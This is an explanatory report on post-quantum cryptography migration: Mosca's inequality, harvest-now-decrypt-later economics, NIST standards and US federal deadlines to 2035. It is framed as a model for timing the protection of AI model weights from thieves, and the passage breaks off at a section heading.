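# Post-quantum migration planning as a model for protecting AI model weights from future attackers

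## Replacing protection before the attack exists

Post-quantum migration means replacing today's public-key cryptography with methods that should also withstand a quantum computer. Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met set up a secret key and check each other's identity. Websites, payments and software updates depend on it. No quantum computer can break it yet, but governments and large companies are already replacing it to fixed deadlines, because the work takes so long that anyone who waited for such a computer would finish too late.

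AI developers have a similar problem. The weights of a trained model, a very large file of numbers, are among the most valuable things they own, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Their current defences stop some thieves but probably not others, and the thieves are getting better tools, including AI. Migration planners have a method for setting a deadline for a threat with no known date. Whether the same method can set dates for protecting model weights is an open question.

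### Secrecy and authenticity

Most encrypted data is sent using a symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which encrypts and decrypts a message with the same key. Symmetric ciphers are fast and strong, but both sides need that key. A browser visiting a site for the first time shares no key with the server, and it cannot send one unencrypted because anyone listening would get it too.

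Key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone is listening. In the Diffie–Hellman method, each side picks a private number, derives a public number from it and sends the public number to the other. Each side then combines its own private number with the other's public one, and both arrive at the same secret. A listener who saw only the public numbers cannot feasibly work it out. The modern version does this arithmetic on elliptic curves. RSA, an older and widely used system, relies on factoring: the owner of a key publishes the product of two very large prime numbers and keeps the primes private. Both methods depend on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Multiplying two primes takes an instant, but recovering them from a large enough product would take a conventional computer billions of years, by the estimate in *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*,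 an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards.

The browser now shares a key with another party but can't yet verify who that party is. An attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the browser and another with the server, then read all the messages while passing them along. Digital signatures prevent this. The server signs the exchange with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. A certificate, signed by a certification authority, ties that public key to the site's name. Manufacturers also use signatures so that a phone or a car can check where a software update came from before installing it.

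An attacker who breaks a key exchange can read traffic, including any recorded years earlier, whereas one who breaks a signature scheme can impersonate people and machines only from that day on. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the draft of NIST's transition plan, that a login that was sound when it took place stays sound.

### What a quantum computer would break

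The mathematician Peter Shor published the attack in 1994, and nobody can yet run it at a useful size. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor a number N, one picks a smaller number a, divides a, a², a³ and so on by N, and looks at the remainders. The remainders eventually repeat from the beginning, and the length of that cycle, r, usually reveals the factors. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so r is 4. Raising 7 to half of r gives 7², or 49, and the numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50. The factors of 15 are the largest divisors it shares with each of them, 3 and 5.

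This works because aʳ − 1 is always a multiple of N, and when r is even it splits into (aʳᐟ² − 1) × (aʳᐟ² + 1). Each bracket then shares a factor with N, unless a was an unlucky choice and the procedure has to be repeated with another. An ordinary computer can do every step easily except finding r, because the cycle is extremely long for the numbers in real RSA keys, which run to hundreds of digits.

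A quantum computer can find r quickly. It holds a great many exponents in superposition, computes the remainders for all of them together, and then makes the possibilities interfere, so that a measurement is likely to give a value from which r can be calculated. Without interference, the measurement would return just one of the possibilities at random. Interference can reveal the cycle because the cycle is a property of the whole sequence of remainders. NIST's explainer leaves out this step when it loosely describes the machine as sifting through all the possible factors at once. The security of elliptic-curve keys depends on the same kind of pattern being hard to find, so the same attack breaks them.

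Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic, and its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) gave 15 as the largest number that a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" by late 2025. It warned against taking comfort from that, because even conservative estimates put the breaking of RSA less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring. Official documents call a code-breaking quantum computer "cryptographically relevant". In a July 2026 interview reproduced in Rehman's *NIST’s Andrew Regenscheid Explains the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NIST mathematician Andrew Regenscheid called current machines "much too small and unstable" to threaten cryptography and said that nobody knows how far off a code-breaking one is.

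AES is much less vulnerable, because a good symmetric cipher has no hidden cycle for Shor's method to find. The best-known general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, only speeds up key guessing. In theory, it cuts the search for a 128-bit key from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which explains the common advice to double key lengths. But those steps have to run one after another, and splitting the search across many machines loses most of the speedup. Cloudflare regards the attack as impractical, and Moody and colleagues do not expect the migration to replace AES.

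The public-key methods must therefore be replaced, and replacements exist. On August 13, 2024, after an eight-year effort, NIST (2024) issued three standards. ML-KEM is for key exchange, and ML-DSA is the main standard for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, which amount to finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. No one has found a fast way to solve these problems on a classical or quantum computer. SLH-DSA also makes signatures, but it uses hash functions, which are older and work quite differently. NIST intends it as the fallback if ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

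The fallback is there in case lattice-based cryptography is broken. In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those underlying the new standards, and experts took ten days to find the error that invalidated it. Cloudflare considers such episodes normal for cryptography, but also sees this one as a reminder of how much now depends on lattices. Many early deployments therefore run an old and a new method together, so that the key stays secret as long as either one remains secure. NIST is also still evaluating further signature schemes, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists a May 2026 report on the second round of that search.

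### Why replacement takes years

The mathematics is largely settled, and the remaining work is installation, which is the slow part. Moody and colleagues estimate that a finished standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use.

The delay arises because many layers have to change in a particular order. Engineers must first revise the protocols, the shared rules by which machines communicate. They can then change the software libraries that programmers use instead of writing their own cryptography, and the tamper-resistant chips and modules that store keys. Certification authorities need new systems for issuing and revoking certificates. Application makers can finish their own part only after all these changes, and most organisations buy their applications, so they have to wait for suppliers who depend on other suppliers.

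The new methods are not drop-in replacements either. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of an ML-DSA signature as 2,420 bytes; an RSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers takes 384. The larger size is a nuisance for a web server and can be an obstacle for a small device on a slow link. Cloudflare describes cryptography as being everywhere, "from dishwasher, to pacemaker, to satellite", and some of the hardware that uses it cannot be changed. Many devices leave the factory with a fixed RSA key size, and some have no way to update the code that checks signatures, so the owner can upgrade only by replacing the device.

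The post-quantum migration has to replace every public-key method at once. Earlier changes were smaller and still took decades. NIST standardised AES in 2001 to replace Triple DES, itself a stopgap for a cipher from 1977, but didn't disallow Triple DES until 2024. SHA-1, a hash function that reduces a document to a short fingerprint for signing, is arguably a worse case. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers intended, and in 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on it for signatures by the end of 2010. Barker and colleagues report that NIST now aims to eliminate SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030. The weakness was public and attacks kept improving, but old systems that were incompatible with new ones still delayed the change.

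The migration has two parts, and key exchange is further along than signatures. By June 2026, more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key exchange, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). A handful of browser makers and large networks control both ends of those connections, which probably explains much of the speed. Signatures involve a longer chain of parties, and the same article describes their transition as having "only just begun".

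Even the two-thirds figure needs care, because a server that supports the new method is not necessarily safe. If it still accepts the old key exchange, an attacker who can tamper with the connection may be able to force both sides back to it. Attackers did this with SSL version 3, an obsolete web protocol that operators had left enabled for old clients. A migration ends when operators turn off the old method, which is the step that breaks things for customers.

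People who do this work disagree about where to begin. Regenscheid advises starting with an inventory of every place an organisation relies on cryptography. TechRadar's *Preparing for post-quantum cryptography* cites a 2026 Gartner survey of security chiefs in which only 8% of organisations had a usable inventory. Cloudflare thinks organisations shouldn't wait for a complete inventory, because it can take a whole procurement cycle to compile and may be out of date by the time it is finished. It would rather they rank their systems by the damage that broken cryptography would do and fix the worst first. Cloudflare sells some of the fixes, but its argument seems sound.

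### What a thief gets from model weights

A language model produces text by passing its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture specifies those operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the model's predictions are good. The weights are therefore the product of the developer's spending on data, chips and research.

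RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is around 750 words. The prices are from an earlier generation of models, but the large gap between them matters because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the weights. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models are terabytes in size, which gives a defender some chance of noticing a copy being transferred out.

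Developers have reasons besides money to protect model weights. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, and cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer has none of this control over a copy on someone else's machines. Models whose developers publish the weights on purpose give some idea of the result. A CBS News report on them is headlined *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

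There is little doubt that these models are in demand. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September 2026 that China-based companies were systematically copying the abilities of American models. The technique is distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation produces only an imitation and doesn't take the weights, but companies that go to this much trouble for an imitation would presumably want the weights too.

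The most recent evidence on whether anyone could get a model's weights is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government.

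A theft of weights cannot be undone. The owner of a leaked password can change it. If a signing key leaks, the certification authority revokes the certificate and the owner makes a new key, so the thief's copy is soon worth little. Replacing stolen weights doesn't disable the thief's copy, because the weights are valuable in themselves and will run on any suitable hardware. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND adds that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Stolen weights do lose value as they age, and few people in late 2026 would go to much trouble to steal a model from early 2023.

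Much the same is true of recorded internet traffic, which nobody can recall and whose contents matter less each year. Migration planners add the years a secret must last to the years the replacement will take, then compare the sum with the years left before the attack arrives. An AI developer could in principle do the same, but with less information. Cryptographers have known since 1994 what the attack is and have had finished replacements since 2024, so the main thing they don't know is when the attack will arrive. For model weights, capable state hackers already exist, but attackers with AI good enough to do most of a skilled team's work do not, and they are likely to emerge gradually. The protection is also a mixture of hardware, procedures and control over staff, which no one can install as a single standard. To use the planners' method, a developer would have to estimate honestly how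 long a stolen model stays worth having, how long the stronger defences take to build, and how soon the stronger attackers will come.

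## Mosca's inequality and the recording of encrypted traffic

Anyone who can tap a cable can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A migration can therefore finish before such a computer exists and still be years too late, because the attacker already holds the messages.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a rule. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argues that public-key systems have to change before large quantum computers exist, and that systems that protect long-term secrets have to change sooner. Slides from CryptoExperts (2016) trace the rule to a 2013 workshop at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and give it in the form most planners use, which is to "worry" if X + Y is greater than Z. X is the shelf life, the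 number of years a secret must last. Y is the migration time. Z is the time until someone builds a large quantum computer or makes "any other relevant advance".

A mathematical breakthrough by AI would also be a relevant advance. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) say there is no evidence so far that AI has cracked modern encryption.

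### Deriving the rule

With time counted in years from today, a message sent in year t must stay secret until year t + X. If the message uses the old encryption and t + X is greater than Z, the year the attack arrives, an attacker who recorded it can read it while it still needs to be secret. Every message sent with the old encryption after year Z − X is therefore exposed. The old encryption stays in use until year Y, so the last messages to rely on it need secrecy until year X + Y. If X + Y is greater than Z, at least those last messages are exposed, and otherwise no messages are.

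If secrets must last 10 years, migration takes 5 years and an attack is 12 years away, the secrecy period and the migration add up to 15 years, which is more than 12. Messages sent before year 2 no longer need secrecy when the attack arrives. Messages sent between year 2 and year 5 are exposed because they still need it, and one sent on the last day of the migration becomes readable three years too soon.

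Halving the migration to two and a half years cuts the exposed traffic from three years' worth to six months' worth, a reduction of five-sixths. The loss probably falls by more than that, because the remaining messages become readable only slightly too early. If each message counts in proportion to how many years too soon an attacker can read it, the loss falls by 97%.

These figures assume that every system switches over on the final day. If systems switch at a steady pace instead, fewer and fewer of them still use the old encryption during the dangerous years, so the five-year migration exposes only about 0.9 years' worth of traffic. A planner who switches the systems with ten-year secrets first and finishes them within two years exposes no traffic.

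The same sum gives the latest safe starting date. A migration that starts in year s finishes in year s + Y, so it has to start by year Z − X − Y. In the example, that is 12 − 10 − 5 = −3, so the work should have begun three years ago. With the shorter migration, it should have begun six months ago.

When the shelf life alone is longer than the time to the attack, no migration is fast enough. Ivezic's *Mosca's Theorem and Post‑Quantum Readiness*, a consultant's guide for security chiefs, gives the example of a company whose data must stay secret for ten years, with a four-year migration and seven years until the attack. The guide concludes that the company must start at once or risk losing some of its data. But everything the company sent in the past three years is already exposed if anyone recorded it, and even finishing the migration tonight would protect only what it sends afterward.

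### Signatures follow a looser rule

Breaking a signature scheme endangers only what happens from that day on, so everyone just needs to stop accepting the old signatures before the attack arrives. The test becomes whether Y is greater than Z. According to the CryptoExperts slides, an organisation that fails the secrecy test can't deliver the years of secrecy it promised, while one that fails the signature test faces the collapse of its systems when the attack comes.

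In the worked example, the secrets are already at risk while the signatures have seven years to spare, which is a good reason to replace key exchange first. But Y has to include the time until the last device stops accepting the old signatures.

Devices that cannot change how they check signatures are especially hard to migrate. Suppose a manufacturer builds a fixed signature check into a machine that lasts 15 years, and sells it until year 5. Some of those machines will still be running in year 20. If attackers can forge the signatures from year 12, those machines will accept forged software updates for eight years. The calculation is the same as for secrets, with the device's life in place of the secret's. Owners can at least scrap a vulnerable device, whereas they cannot delete an attacker's recording of a message. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026)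 reports that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

Keys that stay in use for decades are also a problem, because they give a slow attacker time to work. Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains*, a vendor's report, compares estimates for quantum computers that do not exist yet. A fast design might derive a private key from a public one in about nine minutes, quickly enough to hijack a payment in progress. A slower design might need five days, which is too slow to hijack a payment but fast enough to attack a dormant account whose public key has been visible for years.

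Project Eleven also argues that cryptocurrency has an infinite shelf life and that Mosca's rule therefore reduces to Y > Z. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the premise, because with an infinite X the sum would exceed Z whatever anyone did. The looser test applies because a coin's key is a signing key. A thief has to forge a signature, and once an owner has moved the coins to a new type of key, the old key no longer controls any coins. Coins whose owners have lost their keys can't be moved, so they stay open to theft indefinitely. Project Eleven is more convincing when it points out that attackers don't have to harvest the data themselves, because the ledger is public.

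### When the date is unknown

Nobody knows Z. Mosca stated his forecast as a chance of breaking 2,048-bit RSA by a given year. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) withdrew his estimate of 30 to 40 years because the NSA was behaving as if quantum computers would come much sooner. A planner can replace the single date with a probability for each possible date. The chance that a given piece of data is exposed is then the chance that the attack arrives within X + Y years.

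The table below assumes a 10% chance that the attack arrives within 5 years, 30% within 10, 50% within 15, 65% within 20, 85% within 30 and 90% within 35. The 15-year figure matches expert surveys that put the odds of breaking 2,048-bit RSA within 15 years at roughly even, as summarised in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026). The other figures are only illustrative.

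| How long the secret must last | Risk if migration takes 10 years | Risk if migration takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years (signatures) | 30% | 10% |
| 5 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 65% | 50% |
| 25 years | 90% | 85% |

A planner who used the middle of this forecast, 15 years, as the date would conclude that a system is safe if its data must stay secret for five years and its migration takes another five, since 5 + 5 is well below 15. According to the table, that system has a 30% chance of losing data.

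For 25-year secrets, halving the migration time cuts the exposed traffic from about 8.4 years' worth to 4, averaged over the possible arrival dates. The bottom row doesn't show this because its percentages measure only the chance that any traffic is exposed. That chance falls by just five points, and some loss remains likely at either speed.

To turn such a forecast into a deadline, a planner has to choose an acceptable risk. At 10%, the planner must treat the attack as five years away, which leaves five years to migrate signatures. Systems whose secrets must last five years should finish migrating today, and those whose secrets must last 25 years should have finished 20 years ago. Gupta and Rana (2026) point out in *GAUGE* that every published deadline depends on such a choice, whether or not its publisher made it deliberately.

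### Is anyone recording the traffic?

Ivezic (2026) calls the title question of *Is Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL) Real?* the most common one in board briefings. The public evidence is good on some parts of that question and thin on others.

States have kept messages they could not read. QNu Labs (2026), a vendor of quantum-safe products, cites VENONA, an American project that ran from 1943 to 1980 and read wartime Soviet messages decades after Moscow sent them. It exposed several spies, including the Manhattan Project physicist Klaus Fuchs. The analysts could decrypt the messages because the Soviets had reused key material that was safe to use only once. VENONA is therefore a precedent for storing messages in the hope of reading them later, but it depended on a mistake by the sender, which a quantum attack would not require.

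American law allows such storage. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* sets a five-year limit on keeping private messages to or from Americans that agencies pick up without a court order. The limit does not apply if the message is "enciphered" or if everyone involved appears to be foreign. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) cover a separate programme that targets foreigners abroad under a law known as Section 702. They let the agency keep encrypted material for as long as it is "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis". If analysts decrypt a message, a five-year limit starts on that day.

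These rules state what the agency may do but not how much data it keeps. Just Security's *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans’ Encrypted Data*, written soon after Congress passed the statute, tries to infer the practice from the wording. The article argues that an agency cannot search the text of an encrypted email for a suspect's address, so it would have to collect by type of traffic, such as everything sent through the anonymity network Tor. At the very least, whoever drafted the rules wanted the authority to do that. Officials had told an oversight board that Section 702 collection was targeted and not done in bulk.

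The inference is weaker than it looks, because a collector can choose whose encrypted traffic to keep without reading any of it. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that an encrypted web connection normally still shows its destination address and often the name of the site.

The public evidence that other countries record encrypted traffic is mostly assertion. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications. The agency is in a position to know, but it also wants everyone to migrate faster. One person interviewed by Tech Monitor called large-scale harvesting "a sensible working assumption", which seems about right. In the same article Andersen Cheng, who founded a company that sells quantum-safe encryption, claims that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies have said it is happening. Ivezic writes in a guide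 for security chiefs that adversaries have already been seen doing it, but names no case.

*Harvest Now, Decrypt Later*, an article by another vendor, Quantum Xchange, describes a 2020 incident in which traffic from Google, Amazon, Facebook and more than 200 other networks took a detour through Russia. This is consistent with harvesting, as the company says, but a misconfigured router can cause the same detour.

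There is solid evidence that governments intercept traffic on a large scale and that at least one of them may keep what it cannot yet read. The claim that any of them is storing traffic in bulk for a future quantum computer is an inference. The lack of direct proof is only weak evidence against it, because a passive tap on a fibre-optic cable sets off no alarm and leaves no trace.

### What recording and decrypting would cost

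The inference would be much less plausible if harvesting were prohibitively expensive. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimated the cost of storage. Encrypted data looks random and can't be compressed, so an attacker has to keep nearly every byte. The world's broadband users generate about 8.8 billion terabytes of traffic a year. At commercial cloud prices of around $12 per terabyte per year, keeping 1% of one year's traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and keeping all of it would cost about $107 billion a year. An attacker who keeps harvesting must also pay to store the old recordings, so harvesting 1% of each year's traffic for ten years would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion in total.

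Tape is cheaper, at about $5.25 per terabyte to buy, and can last more than 50 years on a shelf. Enough tape to store 1% of a year's traffic would be a one-time cost of roughly $460 million.

Few attackers need to record 1% of internet traffic. An organisation that sends a terabyte a day produces 365 terabytes a year, which would fit on less than $2,000 worth of tape, so storage is no obstacle for a spy agency that already has access to the traffic. All these figures leave out the cost of interception, which is very low for a state that can order its own telecoms companies to store data but may be very high for one that has to tap a foreign cable.

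Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested both recording and decryption on four common protocols. They recorded traffic on a test machine and modified the software to reveal the private keys that a future quantum computer would calculate. With those keys, they could decrypt the recordings in every test. But the number of keys an attacker needs depends heavily on the protocol. In an older mode of web encryption, one stolen or broken server key decrypts every recorded session with that server. Current protocols create a fresh key for each session, so a quantum computer would have to break each one separately.

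That severely limits how many sessions an attacker could decrypt. The same researchers treat one hour per key as an aggressive assumption about a future machine, and at that rate it would decrypt 8,760 sessions a year. Even at the nine minutes that Project Eleven reports for a fast design, it would decrypt about 58,000 a year, while the world creates something like ten trillion sessions a day. The operators of an early quantum computer would therefore give priority to targets such as diplomats and weapons designers, and would not decrypt most people's web browsing.

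Defenders can increase the number of keys an attacker must break. SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control distant machines, can change keys during a session. In one test with a five-megabyte transfer, the strictest setting used 37 separate keys and increased the data sent by 2.1%. If each key took an hour to break, reading the whole transfer would take 37 hours. But an attacker who wanted only the password sent at the start would need only the first key. Padding messages to fill up the attacker's tapes is a poor defence, because the defender has to transmit every extra byte.

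The migration itself makes harvesting more efficient. Two computers agree on their encryption method in the open, so a collector can see which sessions are quantum-resistant and discard them. As more traffic migrates, the same amount of storage can hold a larger share of the traffic that is still vulnerable.

### Where the formula falls short

Y is usually a guess, because so few organisations have a usable inventory of their cryptography. The guess matters less when secrets are long-lived. In Ivezic's example, the ten-year shelf life already exceeds the seven years to the attack, so the company is in trouble however long its migration takes. The estimate of Y decides the result only when X is well below Z, as it is for every signature system, where X is zero.

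The formula also depends on the new protection holding. Gupta and Rana illustrate the risk with made-up odds of 3% that ML-KEM is broken within five years and 5% that the elliptic-curve method is. A connection that uses both methods would then have a 0.15% chance of failure if the two events are independent. They probably aren't, since an unexpectedly good research team might break both, but there is still a good case for using both methods even if the events are somewhat correlated.

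A more serious complaint is that the formula leaves out the value of the data and the cost of the attack. Blanco-Romero and colleagues fairly object that it sorts data into vulnerable and safe, whereas a real attacker would weigh how much the data is worth against the cost of decrypting it. The formula gives the same answer for a lunch order and a missile design with the same shelf life, but an attacker with trillions of recorded sessions to choose from would be far more likely to decrypt the missile design. The inequality is therefore best read as an upper limit on what could be lost.

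Gupta and Rana supply part of what is missing by treating migration as a decision about when to stop waiting. The planner weighs the cost of migrating against the growing probability of an attack. The best policy is to migrate once that probability passes a threshold, which depends on the cost and on how long the data must stay secret. If the date of the attack were certain, this policy would reduce to Mosca's inequality.

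The refinement matters more when migration is harder. Adding ML-KEM to a web connection takes 2,336 extra bytes, and sending those bytes is less trouble than working out the value of the data. If a hospital would have to replace its scanners to migrate, the value of its data should determine whether it does so.

The last difficulty is that X varies widely. Session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in, are worthless within hours or days. Blanco-Romero and colleagues list confidentiality periods of more than 7 years for financial audits, more than 25 for classified communications and 25 to 50 for health records. Schneier observed in 2015 that the NSA, unlike most people and companies, routinely handles information it wants to keep secret for decades. An organisation therefore needs a separate calculation for each kind of data, and in practice for each connection. A connection that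 carries both short-lived data and patient records must be protected for as long as the patient records need to stay secret.

A single deadline cannot suit secrets with different lifetimes. Gupta and Rana calculated the risk implied by the 2035 deadline in NIST's draft transition plan as about 18% for secrets that must last 5 years and about 83% for those that must last 30. The exact figures deserve some suspicion, because the calculation adds three years of migration after the date when the old methods are supposed to be gone, which makes sense only if the work overruns. An 18% chance of an attack by 2043 is also hard to reconcile with survey estimates of about even odds within 15 years. But whatever the forecast, giving the 30-year secrets the same protection as the 5-year ones would require a deadline 25 years earlier, in 2010.

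## Government deadlines: the United States moves from 2035 to 2030

The 2035 deadline comes from National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), which President Biden signed in May 2022. Its goal was to remove as much quantum risk from federal systems as feasible by 2035. Six months later, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) required each agency, as a first step, to put someone in charge of the migration and report every year on which of its systems used vulnerable cryptography. No agency had to replace anything by a particular date, which was reasonable while NIST was still finishing the replacement standards.

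The NSA sets the rules for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, and it began with purchasing. In September 2022 it published CNSA 2.0, a list of approved algorithms with dates for each kind of product. From January 1, 2027, anything new the government acquires for these systems must support the list unless the NSA makes an exception. Existing systems must switch between 2030 and 2033, with network equipment and software signing among the first. A purchasing date works even if nobody knows where the old cryptography is, because the government stops buying equipment that supports only the old algorithms, and the equipment it already has wears out. Even a router bought under the old rules on the last day of 2026 will be seven years old at the end of 2033.

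### What falls due, and for whom

In June 2026, Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set fixed dates for other federal systems. Agencies must move their high value assets and high impact systems to post-quantum key exchange by December 31, 2030, and to post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. A high value asset is information or a system that the government has designated as especially important, such as a database with millions of federal employees' records (Goldberg and Voci, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, Cloudflare's response to the order). A high impact system is one where a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would do severe harm. National security systems stay on the NSA's schedule.

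Some press accounts made the order sound broader than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reported that agencies would have to complete their migration by 2030, or 2031 at the latest. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the order brought the government's timeline forward by four to five years. That is true of high value assets and high impact systems, but the order sets no date for anything else an agency runs. (Both articles also number the order 14409. The Federal Register printed it as 14412.)

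GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* gives a third date, January 2, 2030. That is the deadline for supporting TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Post-quantum key exchange on the web builds on TLS 1.3, but a TLS 1.3 connection is not necessarily quantum-resistant.

OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), known as M-26-15, came out two days after the order and sets the rest of the schedule. It also applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to systems with highly sensitive data and to any others that an agency considers especially vulnerable to a quantum attack. Remaining systems have until 2035, though that date depends on the risk and on what suppliers offer. M-26-15 keeps NSM-10's goal of reducing as much quantum risk as feasible but moves the deadline from 2035 to the end of 2030.

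| Date | What has to happen | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases support CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| January 2, 2030 | Systems support TLS 1.3 | Federal agencies |
| December 31, 2030 | Key exchange is post-quantum | High value assets, high impact systems and others that agencies rank as priorities |
| December 31, 2030 | Contractors meet NIST's post-quantum standards | Covered federal contractors, if a planned rule takes effect |
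| End of 2031 | Signatures are post-quantum | The same priority systems |
| 2030 to 2033 | Existing systems switch to CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| 2035 | Migration is complete | Agencies' remaining systems |

The contractor date is not binding yet. The order only requires regulators to publish a proposed rule by December 19, 2026. If the rule takes effect as planned, contractors will have to meet NIST's signature standards a year before the agencies they supply do. Power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure get help with their plans but have no deadline.

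### The parts of a migration programme

An agency first has to find its cryptography. Manual searches are too slow for networks of this size, so M-26-15 recommends scanners that detect which protocols a server offers and tools that look for cryptographic functions in code. The results go into a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists the algorithms in a piece of hardware or software. The cybersecurity agency CISA has until March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of such a list. Goldberg and Voci point out that the list leaves out systems that should use encryption but don't. It also records keys without their purpose, so an agency can't use it to tell which keys matter.

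Agencies then rank their systems using the high value and high impact categories that already exist for other security purposes, so they don't have to invent a new scale. M-26-15 adds two criteria, one covering data that an agency expects to be "mission-sensitive in 2030" and the other covering login systems that depend on vulnerable algorithms. Equipment that cannot run the new methods gets priority for replacement or retirement. For everything else, agencies should combine the change with upgrades they have already planned, such as a move to the cloud. This is cheaper, but delays in those projects can also delay the migration.

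NIST then withdraws the old algorithms in two steps. Moody and colleagues issued the final version of NIST's transition plan, IR 8547, in October 2026. It deprecates the quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2030, which means agencies may still use them at their own risk, and disallows them in federal systems after 2035. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the five years in between are for lower-risk systems and older technology.

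The 2024 draft was more lenient. Its table of signature methods, preserved in a document from the energy-industry standards body NAESB, deprecated only the weakest approved keys after 2030, including 2,048-bit RSA. Stronger keys would have remained fully acceptable until NIST disallowed them. When Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list, in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a reader, Mike Gardiner, called this odd and asked why NIST didn't deprecate everything in 2030 or 2033. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. This is more logical, since a longer key is much harder for an ordinary computer to break but only modestly harder for a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm.

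Products must also pass validation, because agencies may use only cryptographic modules that NIST's programme has approved. The programme checks that each algorithm works correctly and that the random numbers are random enough. Goldberg and Voci, whose company has often gone through the process, say it was designed for a time when cryptography hardly changed. Now every supplier needs approval for new algorithms within the same few years, and a backlog could delay products that are otherwise ready. The order gives NIST until December 19 to revise the process. Goldberg and Voci would like it to follow the government's cloud programme, which lets suppliers use an updated module before its final validation. Users would then get fixes sooner, but they would also get some mistakes that the tests would have caught.

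Hybrids, which combine old and new methods, also need validation. Ivezic reports that the final IR 8547 confirms a route for validating hybrid key exchange. OMB leaves the choice of hybrids to each agency. It warns that they are "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", although they protect against a flaw in the new algorithms.

The government influences suppliers mostly through purchasing. According to Mondaq, a June 2025 order required a list of product categories in which agencies should buy only post-quantum products. CISA lists cloud platforms, browsers, web servers and messaging software as widely available in post-quantum form. It lists routers, firewalls, email, databases and the systems that issue certificates and check identities as still "transitioning". An agency can therefore require post-quantum products for much of its web traffic today, but not yet for the equipment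 that most of its signatures depend on.

The last part is crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly without rebuilding the system around it. M-26-15 recommends naming the algorithm in a settings file rather than in the program itself, so that administrators can change it without new software. Goldberg and Voci had criticised the order for leaving agility out. OMB included it two days later, though it had up to 90 days to issue guidance. HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* takes the speed as a sign that officials had prepared the memorandum alongside the order. The final text still shows signs of editing, since it lists five migration phases and then calls for agency milestones for "all three".

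### Costs and progress

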